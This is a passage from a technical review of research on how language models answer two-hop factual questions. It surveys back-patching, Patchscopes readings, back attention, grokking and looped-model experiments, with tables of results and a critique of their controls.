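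*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that two-hop ability develops late. It tested models on questions about birth years that left the intermediate person unnamed. After training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% accuracy without background text, and most models stayed close to random guessing.

### Where the two steps take place

The reuse argument in its current form comes from Biran and colleagues, who wrote 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. To remove shortcuts, they discarded a question for any model that could answer it with part of the wording missing. For example, they discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left 70,000 to 74,000 questions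 per model.

They then compared two samples of questions. In the "correct" sample, the model correctly answered both the full question and its first half. In the "failed" sample, it correctly answered each half separately but not the full question. The failed sample contained 202 to 595 questions, depending on the model.

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable. They looked for the bridge entity (John Lennon) at the last token of "Imagine", and for the answer (Yoko Ono) at the final "is". They could read the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases. The table gives the average first layer over the successful cases.

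| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, correct sample | Bridge entity, failed sample | Answer, correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, which is consistent with the model taking the two steps in order. The evidence that failures come from a late first step is weaker. The bridge entity becomes readable later in the failed sample in four of the models, but in one of those by only 0.2 layers.

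When the model succeeds, the answer is first readable with Patchscopes about 38–51% of the way through the layers, so the second step does not come especially late. This estimate could be too early, because Patchscopes may complete a lookup that the original state had only prepared. Biran and colleagues also checked when a sublayer first wrote the predicted word into the final position as its top token. On average this happened much later, at around layer 25 of 32 for the MLPs of Llama 2 7B.

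To trace information from "Imagine" to "is", they blocked attention between the two positions in seven consecutive layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at "is", both with Patchscopes and in each sublayer's output there. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Llama 3 8B shows most clearly what might go wrong. In its correct sample, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the first sign of a transfer at layer 10.2. In its failed sample, the transfer came first, at layer 7.5, and the bridge entity appeared only at layer 11.9. The model may have been moving information out of "Imagine" before it had identified the song's performer.

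Part of that reversal may come from how Biran and colleagues measured transfers. In the correct sample, blocking attention counted as a detection only if it made the answer wrong. In the failed sample, any change in the generated text counted, which is a looser standard and easier to meet in an early layer.

Biran and colleagues suggest that a model might fail to answer a two-hop question because it runs out of layers, passes information on before that information is ready, or has to take the second step in layers that lack the necessary fact. Only the last explanation requires facts to be missing from the later layers.

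### The back-patching procedure

To test whether early layers could supply the second fact, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. For one question and one token position, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state v at a source layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again up to an earlier target layer, such as layer 5.
3. Replace the hidden state at the same position in the target layer with v.
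4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.
5. Repeat this for every pair of layers in which the target is below the source.

The procedure needs no training and no knowledge of the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 such pairs.

| Model | Pairs of layers | Failed questions solved by patching "Imagine" | Failed questions solved by patching "is" |
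|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

Biran and colleagues regard these rates, 32% to 66%, as strong evidence that the second step needs abilities that the early layers have and the later ones sometimes lack. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct sample correct. That figure provides very little information, because reaching it requires only one harmless pair of layers per question, and copying a state down by a single layer will often change nothing important.

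In Llama 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked best when the source layer was low. Biran and colleagues think these patches give the model a better chance of completing the first step. Patches at "is" worked best from a high source layer to a low target layer, as we would expect if the early layers were retrieving the second fact. The results for "is" are therefore more relevant to reuse.

### How many successes could come from chance

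With hundreds of attempts per question, even a very unreliable method can look successful. If each attempt had an independent probability p of giving the right answer by luck, the probability of at least one success in N attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 496 independent attempts had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 39%. At 0.2% per attempt, it would be 63%. The attempts aren't independent, since neighbouring pairs of layers produce similar results, so luck would contribute less than this for the same chance per attempt. But the chance per attempt could easily be higher than 0.2%. The model already stores both facts, so the right answer may rank second or third among its possible outputs, and a small disturbance could move it to first.

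The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 13B has more pairs than Llama 2 7B but a lower success rate. The figures should be compared with a search over just as many pairs that uses a state with no useful information, such as one from an unrelated question. Biran and colleagues do not include this comparison in their main results.

Several later studies provide parts of this comparison. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) back-patched the last token of two-hop weekday questions in the 36-layer model SmolLM3-3B. The control inserted a state from another question with a different answer. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retested the best two. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the model was with the question's own state than with the control state.

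| Run | Layer 16 to layer 13 | Layer 19 to layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First, 210 questions | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third, the original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

Serval concludes that effects of this size are not a reliable guide to where the second step happens, because the better pair changed between runs. The patch from layer 16 to 13 did beat its control every time, so there may be a small real effect. But accuracy with the model's own state was only 33–40% in the first two runs, and SmolLM3 solves about 36% of two-hop weekday questions with no patch at all. Some of the advantage over the control may simply mean that a state from the wrong question does harm. (Counting weekdays may also work differently from recalling facts about people.)

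*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) hints at how often a patch's content is irrelevant. The study took patches from a run in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning and inserted them into a run in which it answered directly. In 20.7% of the cases where a patch had worked, a random vector of the same length also worked.

Fixing the layers in advance avoids the problem of many attempts. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) always copied hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the token positions. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions that the model had failed. The search over all layer pairs solved 41–42% of the questions that the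 same model had failed.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not exclude questions whose facts the model didn't know. They also seem to have trained their classifier on patches from the same 1,024 questions, which would inflate the result. Even so, much of back-patching's success appears to depend on choosing the layers separately for each question, after seeing which choice works.

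Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, make the same point about per-question selection. They tried a narrower kind of patch in two ordinary transformers, moving only the attention query from a later layer to an earlier one, on questions whose facts were in the prompt. It recovered at most 8.9 percentage points more failed answers than a query from another question did. (Their main experiments concern looped models, where a fixed patch works far better.)

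### Early facts, extra computation or a clearer input

Suppose that some back-patches succeed for a reason other than chance. There are still at least three possible reasons:

- **Access to early facts.** An early MLP stores the fact about Lennon's wife and retrieves it once it receives a state that represents Lennon.
- **Extra computation.** The patched state passes through some layers a second time, and the additional steps help whatever those layers store.
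- **A clearer input.** Later tokens read the patched position while it already contains a finished representation of Lennon, so they no longer copy an unfinished one.

The third explanation has the best direct evidence, although that evidence comes from a different kind of error. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studied questions that depend on earlier context. A typical prompt contains the sentences "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." among unrelated text and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. The paper's hypothesis is that the model fails when the question's tokens use the representation of "bank" before it reflects which kind of bank is meant.

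They back-patched the word "bank" in Gemma 2 9B and, like Biran and colleagues, accepted any pair of layers that worked. Their controls were better. One tried random noise 20 times at each layer tested and improved accuracy only slightly, so chance doesn't seem to explain these successes. (The noise had a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of the state's values, which is a much gentler change than replacing the whole state.)

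The other control, frozen back-patching, inserts the same state into every layer from the target up to the source. The word "bank" then gets no extra processing, but later tokens can access its new state at earlier layers. The gains were similar to those from ordinary back-patching, so a back-patch can work without extra computation at the patched word, including any retrieval from the early MLPs there.

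Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found something comparable in models that process images. Image tokens come to resemble the matching text tokens only in later layers, after the tokens in the rest of the prompt have attended to them. Copying the image tokens' later states back into earlier layers improved accuracy on image questions by 4.6 percentage points on average. Nikankin and colleagues did the same with text prompts to check for the effect of extra computation, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. The benefit was limited when the model had to recall a fact about a pictured person or landmark, which is the task closest to the second step of the Imagine question.

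A clearer input to later tokens could explain many successful patches at "Imagine", since those tokens attend to that position. It can't explain successes at the final "is", because no later prompt token attends to it. With frozen back-patching at "is", the state leaving the source layer would be the same as in the original run, so the model would produce the same next token. If the successes at "is" are not due to chance, the second run through the layers must contribute to them.

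That contribution could still be extra computation. For example, a second pass lets attention in the early layers collect information from "Imagine" again, using a state that better specifies what is needed. Jan and colleagues kept the number of extra steps fixed on 128 questions by always copying a state down five layers. Accuracy was highest when the source was around layers 10 to 12 and fell for later sources, so the choice of layers matters too. It is unclear from this result whether the better layers hold the missing facts or are only better at processing states from nearby layers.

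A more direct test would combine back-patching with fact editing. Researchers could use an editor such as ROME to store an invented spouse for John Lennon in layer 6, and then back-patch "is" from layer 20 to layer 5. If the model answered with the invented name only with the patch, the name must have come from layer 6, because extra steps through unedited layers couldn't produce a name stored only there.

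### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The reuse argument and these tests rest on the assumption that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this for longer chains. They took questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a fact-editing benchmark, and kept those where the model correctly answered the full question and each individual step. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity was readable.

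| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

When Llama 3 8B is given four-hop questions, the answer is readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity, which is readable at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A model that worked through the chain one fact at a time would need to find the first bridge entity before the answer.

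By this measure, though, the average order reverses in only one of the six rows. On two-hop questions, where the reuse argument began, the bridge entity comes first by a wide margin in both models.

Besides averages, Liu and colleagues looked at individual questions in Llama 3 for which both entities were readable at some layer. Contrary to the expected order, the answer became readable at a strictly earlier layer than the other entity in 37.2% of the two-hop questions, 46.0% of the three-hop questions and 69.8% of the four-hop questions.

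Some of these early answers may be accidental. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce more or less random text from very early layers, and that this text often includes common names such as countries and cities. If the answer to a question is a country, it may appear by chance. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs that were least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but with one version of the filter the gap shrank to 0.17 layers (5.76 against 5.93). It would be more informative to count how often the same answer appears when Patchscopes reads states from unrelated questions.

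Liu and colleagues extend to longer chains the account in which early MLPs enrich the subject and later attention extracts the answer. In their version, the shallow layers also recall entities from the end of the chain. Recall can happen at the subject, building up over the layers, but also at later tokens, where the wording seen so far already suggests an answer. In their notation, the probability of the answer e given the question x is a sum over possible paths π:

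P(e | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(e | π, x)

One path from the question to the answer goes through each bridge entity in turn. Another is direct, and Liu and colleagues compare it to intuition. A model that stores every necessary fact can still fail because the full question triggers too little recall in the early layers or because the later attention layers don't select the right entity strongly enough.

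The researchers replaced single activations in a normal run with noisy versions to test whether early recall at the end of the prompt affects the answer. In GPT-J, disturbing early-layer activations at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing those at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3, it did much less. This is hard to reconcile with the Patchscopes readings, because Llama 3 is the model in which the average order reverses. An answer that is readable at layer 4 in Llama 3 may have little influence on the model's output.

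On this account, the early layers recall too little on the first pass, and back-patching works because inserting a more informative state from a deep layer helps them recall entities from later in the chain. This explanation does not require the model to have resolved the first hop too late. Liu and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and did not run back-patching experiments themselves.

This account is still partly compatible with the reuse argument. Liu and colleagues place most recall in shallow MLPs, so a successful back-patch would still mean that early weights supply facts when they receive a later state. They reject the claim that the steps happen in a fixed order. If they are right, identifying the bridge entity too late is also a less convincing explanation for failure, because a model can sometimes reach the answer without identifying it.

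### Training lower layers to read higher ones

Back-patching requires someone to choose the layers for each question. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) trained a small addition to the model that lets a lower layer draw useful information from higher layers without this manual choice.

They first examined failures on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". This wording is harder than the Imagine question because the model processes "Mozart" before it reaches either relation. Among 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B ranked the right person (Leopold) highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) in 42.4%, and Mozart's own spouse in the remaining 5.3%.

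To find out why, Yu and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the log probability of a word s:

importance = log p(s | v + h) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the state entering the layer and v is the neuron's contribution. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge entity, it relied heavily on the state at the position of "mother" around layer 28 of 32. That state strongly favours "Maria", because "Maria" correctly continues "Mozart's mother is". Layers 28 to 31 then raised the probability of "Leopold" too, but not enough to overtake "Maria".

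Yu and colleagues say their findings partly agree with those of Biran and colleagues, since the useful information does arrive late. But they also find that the deeper layers hold some of the knowledge needed for the second step, so the right answer is present but outscored by other answers. In their analysis, layers 7 to 20 add general features of a person, and layers 20 to 31 combine those features with a relation to produce a name. Feeding Maria's representation back into a low layer would let both groups of layers process it.

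Ordinary attention computes its queries, keys and values from the same layer's hidden states, h:

A = softmax( (h W_q)(h W_k)ᵀ / √d′ ) (h W_v) W_o

Back attention computes the queries from a lower layer's states, h_low, and the keys and values from higher layers' states, h_high, using new weight matrices:

B = softmax( (h_low W′_q)(h_high W′_k)ᵀ / √d′ ) (h_high W′_v) W′_o

In both formulas, d′ is the length of the query and key vectors. The model first runs normally to compute the higher states, then runs again from the chosen lower layer with B added to that layer's input. Back-patching replaces a state at one position, whereas back attention adds a learned mixture of states from several positions and layers.

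Yu and colleagues first trained tiny models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%, with 56.7% as many parameters as the two-layer model. They then tried back attention on each layer of the original Llama 7B, one at a time, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. It helped most at layer 6, where it raised accuracy on sums of three numbers from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the gains declined steadily in higher layers.

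They used layer 6 for their main tests on four newer models. The table shows accuracy on the two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, before and after back attention was added.

| Model | Two-hop, before | Two-hop, after | MultiArith, before | MultiArith, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% | 21.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
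| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 47.2% |

These gains, unlike those from back-patching, don't depend on picking the best of hundreds of attempts for each question. The learned attention in the Mozart example also roughly fits the reuse argument. At the final position, layer 6 draws mainly on the state of "mother" from layers 27 to 30, where the bridge entity is clearest.

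The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because Yu and colleagues trained the new weights on each task and compared the result with the original model, which had no such training. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the questions or the kinds of answers they have. The new weights add only about 0.002% to Llama 3's 8 billion parameters, but even a small amount of training can teach a model a format. A fairer baseline would be a trained attention module of the same size that reads layer 6's own states.

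The arithmetic results also suggest that extra computation explains part of the effect. Back attention greatly improved addition, which doesn't require a second fact about a person. In the tiny models, back attention worked about as well as a second layer with its own weights.

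## Controlled training experiments on where facts are stored

Editing and back-patching experiments use models whose training text is mostly unknown. Nobody can say how often Llama 3's training text mentioned John Lennon's marriage, or whether it named Lennon or only described him. Training a model from scratch on invented facts removes that uncertainty, because the researcher decides which facts exist, which appear in two-hop examples, and in which position. The researcher can then test directly whether the model needs to store facts twice.

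### How much storage each method needs

Suppose there are 1,000 invented people, each linked by 10 relations (mother, boss, best friend and so on) to others chosen at random. Identifying one person in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. The formulas from Johnston and colleagues give the number of bits needed to answer every two-hop question about these people, where N is the number of people and R the number of relations.

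| Method | What the model stores | Formula | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | 100,000 answers | N · R² · log₂ N | 1,000,000 |
| One table of facts, used twice | 10,000 facts | N · R · log₂ N | 100,000 |
| Two copies of the table | 20,000 facts | 2 · N · R · log₂ N | 200,000 |

Memorising costs R times as much as a single table, so it gets relatively worse as relations are added. A second copy only ever doubles the cost. (Every method must also store the names. Johnston and colleagues drew theirs from about 400 billion combinations, which adds about 39 bits per person.)

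To make these storage requirements testable, Johnston and colleagues used an earlier finding that well-trained transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, and ignoring the names, the example needs about 50,000 parameters for one reusable table, 100,000 for two copies and 500,000 for memorising every answer. The size at which models master the questions is therefore a clue to the method they use.

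### What the measured scaling showed

Johnston and colleagues trained small Llama-type models, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and usually four layers, on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations and four other attributes, such as a birth city. They used each model's remaining errors to estimate how much information it had stored. The estimate depends on how the model is assumed to store the facts, because a model that keeps two copies must store more information to reach the same accuracy.

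For models that answered directly, assuming two copies fitted far better than the alternatives. The estimates came close to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as the models ran out of new facts to learn. For models that wrote out the intermediate person first, the scaling approached that of a single table, as expected if they used the same weights for both steps.

These results moderately support duplicate storage. The test assumes that models store 2 bits per parameter, but the models trained only on single facts reached about 1.6. That gap is smaller than the factor of two between storing one copy and storing two, so it doesn't overturn the result. However, the curves also bent in ways the simple theory doesn't predict, and 12-layer models gave less consistent results.

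The same models also failed as we would expect if they stored two copies of the facts. Johnston and colleagues removed seven components from the two-hop training questions, such as a particular first person or a particular second fact, while still training the models on every fact on its own. Models that answered directly could answer a new question only if both of its halves had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. Models that first wrote out the intermediate person did better, but not reliably. They could always answer questions with held-out second facts, never those with held-out first people, and only sometimes those with the other held-out components.

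Some small models never learned to answer two-hop questions by combining single facts, even though this takes less storage than memorising each answer. When each person in the training data had only 4 relations, learning one two-hop answer reduced the total training error 2.5 times as much as learning one single fact. Memorised two-hop answers apparently left these models no room to store the single facts. Linear probes could not distinguish these models from the ones that generalised, because the bridge entity was equally easy to read in both.

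### A transformer that slowly learns to combine facts

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, with 20 randomly assigned to each of 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples, which combine two facts, used only 38,000 of them (95%) and held out the other 2,000.

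The main run had 7.2 two-hop examples for every familiar fact. After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99% of its training examples right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of familiar facts. Its score on new combinations kept improving with further training and approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

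The model scored zero on questions built from held-out facts. Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps and saw no improvement. Larger models learned in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

Grokking may happen because storing the facts twice takes fewer items than memorising every answer. To memorise everything, the model must store 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers, whereas two copies of the facts take at most 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items. Consistent with this, grokking came earlier with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

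### The division at layer 5

Wang and colleagues traced how the model found its answers using the logit lens and a variant of causal tracing that swaps one input token for another instead of adding noise, which keeps the hidden states closer to those the model normally produces. On 300 two-hop questions, the computation divided at layer 5. The layers up to layer 5 retrieved the first fact and stored the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, while the second relation remained at its own position. The later layers combined the bridge entity and the second relation to produce the answer.

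When grokking began, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but changing the state that held it had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew greatly during grokking. The model probably answered from memory at first and built the second lookup later.

The right bridge entity and relation were also present at layer 5 for held-out questions, so the failure must come from the layers above. According to Wang and colleagues, the upper layers learn to store a fact only if some two-hop training example uses it as the second step. No example used the held-out facts that way, so the upper layers never stored them.

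A companion experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup needs the other's result. The model retrieved both facts in parallel in its lower layers, and it did generalise to held-out facts. A transformer can evidently combine facts it has only seen separately, as long as the lookups are independent.

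### Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers

If the upper layers fail because they lack a copy of the held-out facts, giving them the lower layers' weights should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, in a model trained with 12.6 two-hop examples per familiar fact. The model began to answer held-out questions, but it learned them much more slowly than questions about familiar facts.

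Unlike back-patching, this comparison holds computation fixed, since both models run eight layers. The model with sharing also has fewer parameters, so neither extra computation nor extra capacity can explain its improvement.

Sharing weights changes the model's access to the facts, but it also requires the same weights to process both raw tokens and intermediate hidden states. This encourages the model to represent an entity the same way in both. Either change could have enabled the model to answer the held-out questions.

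### Which of the two facts is held out

Wang and colleagues' held-out questions each combined two held-out facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions separately. With enough training, a model could use a held-out fact in the first step, but it consistently failed when the second step needed one.

The researchers also removed some familiar facts from the training data, but only where they served as second steps. The model was still trained on these facts as first steps, yet it failed on new questions that needed them as second steps. Its other answers did not get worse. The more often a fact appeared as a second step in training, the earlier the model could use it in that position.

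In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang team that developed the fact editor IFMET) repeated the four-way test with the same numbers of layers, entities and facts as Wang and colleagues. They trained a standard model for 3.5 million steps and a looped model, whose lower four layers share weights with its upper four, for about 1.2 million. The scores below are the proportion of correct answers.

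| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | about 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Held out | Familiar | over 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Familiar | Held out | close to 0 | 0.97 |
| Held out | Held out | close to 0 | 0.84 |

The looped model succeeds in both rows where the standard model fails. Its exact scores are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues give different values for the second row (0.80) and the last row (0.60).

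### Why a held-out first fact works

The lower layers store every fact, including held-out ones, because answering single-fact questions requires it. For a held-out fact to work as a first step, the lower layers only have to produce the bridge entity in a form the upper layers can use.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer-5 hidden state for the bridge entity in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity taken from a different single fact. In the Imagine example, this would mean replacing the state for Lennon produced by "the performer of Imagine" with one produced by another description of him. If the upper layers process the two states the same way, the answer should still be Yoko Ono.

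Early in training, these swaps seldom worked. The success rate rose first for states from familiar facts, at about the time the model began to answer new combinations of familiar facts. It rose later for states from held-out facts, along with accuracy on questions whose first fact was held out. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model's answers depended on the state at that position.

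A model can fail at two-hop questions even when the bridge entity is readable from its hidden states. Using the logit lens, Ye and colleagues identified 92% of the bridge entities that came from familiar facts while the model was still only memorising and could not yet answer new two-hop questions. The model began to succeed when its hidden states for the same entity became similar to one another.

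### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model fails on a held-out second fact because training on single facts doesn't train the upper layers to retrieve it. When the prompt is just "John Lennon" and "spouse", the lower layers retrieve Yoko Ono by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert that result into an output token.

One test measured how simple the upper layers' work is. Zhang and colleagues fitted a matrix W to predict the final hidden state h_L at the relation's position from the state h_l there after an earlier layer:

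h_L ≈ W · h_l

This worked almost perfectly for single facts from layer 5 onwards, but much less well at the second relation in two-hop questions. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because at layer 5 the bridge entity is still at another position, and no matrix applied only to the second relation's state could recover it. The good fit for single facts is therefore the more useful result.

Another test blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation's position to the subject in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. For two-hop questions, blocking the path from the bridge entity in the same layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect. The upper layers look up the second fact in a two-hop question, but not the fact in a single-fact question.

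### A missing fact or one the model cannot use

Wang and colleagues say that the upper layers lack the held-out facts. Zhang and colleagues say that the upper layers were trained on those facts but learned only to turn a finished answer into an output, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure.

These explanations overlap. A mapping from a representation of Yoko Ono to the token "Yoko Ono" contains nothing about whom Lennon married. If the upper layers learned only that mapping, they lack the fact, and Zhang and colleagues have explained why they never acquired it. The alternative is that the upper layers store the link from Lennon to Ono but respond only to a representation of Lennon that differs from the one they receive.

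Zhang and colleagues also tried training the upper layers on the held-out facts. They collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation. For each held-out fact, they fed the states for its subject and relation directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer, alternating this with ordinary training. Neither kind of training included two-hop questions about held-out facts. After 7,750 steps, accuracy had risen substantially on both kinds of question that the model had previously failed.

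This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the improvement. The extra training may have written the facts into the upper layers' weights, or the facts may already have been stored there and the training made them respond to the states from the lower layers. Training the upper layers on half of the held-out facts and then testing the other half would be more informative. Better scores on the untrained half would mean that the facts were already stored. If only the trained half improved, the facts had probably been missing.

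In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues used raw embeddings instead of layer-5 states. After each round of ordinary training, they fed the embeddings of every fact's subject and relation into the fifth layer, so that the upper four layers had to learn all 40,000 facts. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on questions where only the second fact was held out. A deliberately created second copy can therefore replace shared weights, at least for the second step. But the extra training damaged the first step. Accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6% on questions where only the first fact was held out, and was only about 4% where both were held out. Training the two halves of the model separately raised these figures to 25% and 15%, still far below those of the looped model.

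### Evidence that the form of the bridge entity matters

The cleanest evidence on whether the form of the input matters comes from models with shared weights, because their second step has access to every stored fact. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a looped model that feeds the bridge entity from the first pass into the second. They varied only the form of that input and kept the facts in the same weights. When the model passed on the entity as an ordinary token embedding, it answered about 99% of held-out questions correctly. When it passed on the hidden state instead, it answered about 2% correctly, although the first pass had identified the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of cases.

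Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of the same thing in their looped model. They compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 when the model processes a two-hop question with its state at layer 1 when the prompt names that entity. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly zero in the standard one. This supports the earlier concern that a back-patched state may not work as a key in a standard model's early layers.

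Training data can also change the form in which facts are stored. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples in which the model must return the bridge entity it is given. These examples contain no new facts, and the model shares no weights between layers, yet it learns to answer held-out two-hop questions. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified setting. They bring the vector for the source entity close to the vector for the bridge entity, so what the model has learned about the bridge entity carries over to the source.

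In the standard example, the vector for "Imagine" would come to resemble the one for "John Lennon", and the model could get from either to Yoko Ono in a single lookup. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* therefore calls the one-layer version of this solution a shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning. The result shows that a standard model can work around the missing copy, but not that the upper layers had one.

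### How many two-hop examples a looped model needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested looped models with a Llama-type architecture and with facts from Wikidata written as natural language. Every setup scored at least 0.97 when the second fact was familiar. The table gives the scores for held-out second facts.

| Architecture and facts | Only second fact held out | Both facts held out |
|---|---|---|
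| GPT type, invented | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama type, invented | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT type, Wikidata | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama type, Wikidata | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The real names and sentences make the result more general, but the selection of facts was far from natural. To keep a ratio of 7.2 two-hop examples per familiar fact, Zhang and colleagues chose a dense network of facts around 100 very well-connected people. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common benchmark based on Wikipedia.

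The ratio seems to matter greatly. Zhang and Chen used two two-hop examples per familiar fact, and their plain looped model never answered more than 1.2% of held-out questions correctly. Doubling the number of examples did not help. Their test was also stricter, because they held out whole entities, which had never served as a bridge in training. In the experiments by Wang et al. and Zhang et al., a held-out fact concerns entities that also appear in familiar facts, so the model has usually practiced with the same bridge entity and a different relation.

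Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, held out whole people in a similar way, using standard models and ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained GPT-2 models on them from scratch. The held-out people appeared only in their own biographies, while the others also appeared in two-hop text. In the baseline test, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out people but about 1% of two-hop questions.

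Nine ways of adding training text about the other people left two-hop accuracy for the held-out group at 1–2%. The best of them raised accuracy to 76% for people who did appear in such text. The added text had an effect only if it did not name the bridge entity (the intermediate person). Examples that named this person gave only 2% accuracy when used alone, presumably because the model could read the name instead of retrieving it.

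### Placing facts in chosen layers of a pretrained model

Small models trained from scratch may lack something that large pretrained models have, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They used 693 pairs of facts, each in 30 wordings. An example pair is that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

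All four models learned the individual facts, and they could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. But when they answered the test questions directly, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the right answer was no more probable than the answer to another test question picked at random.

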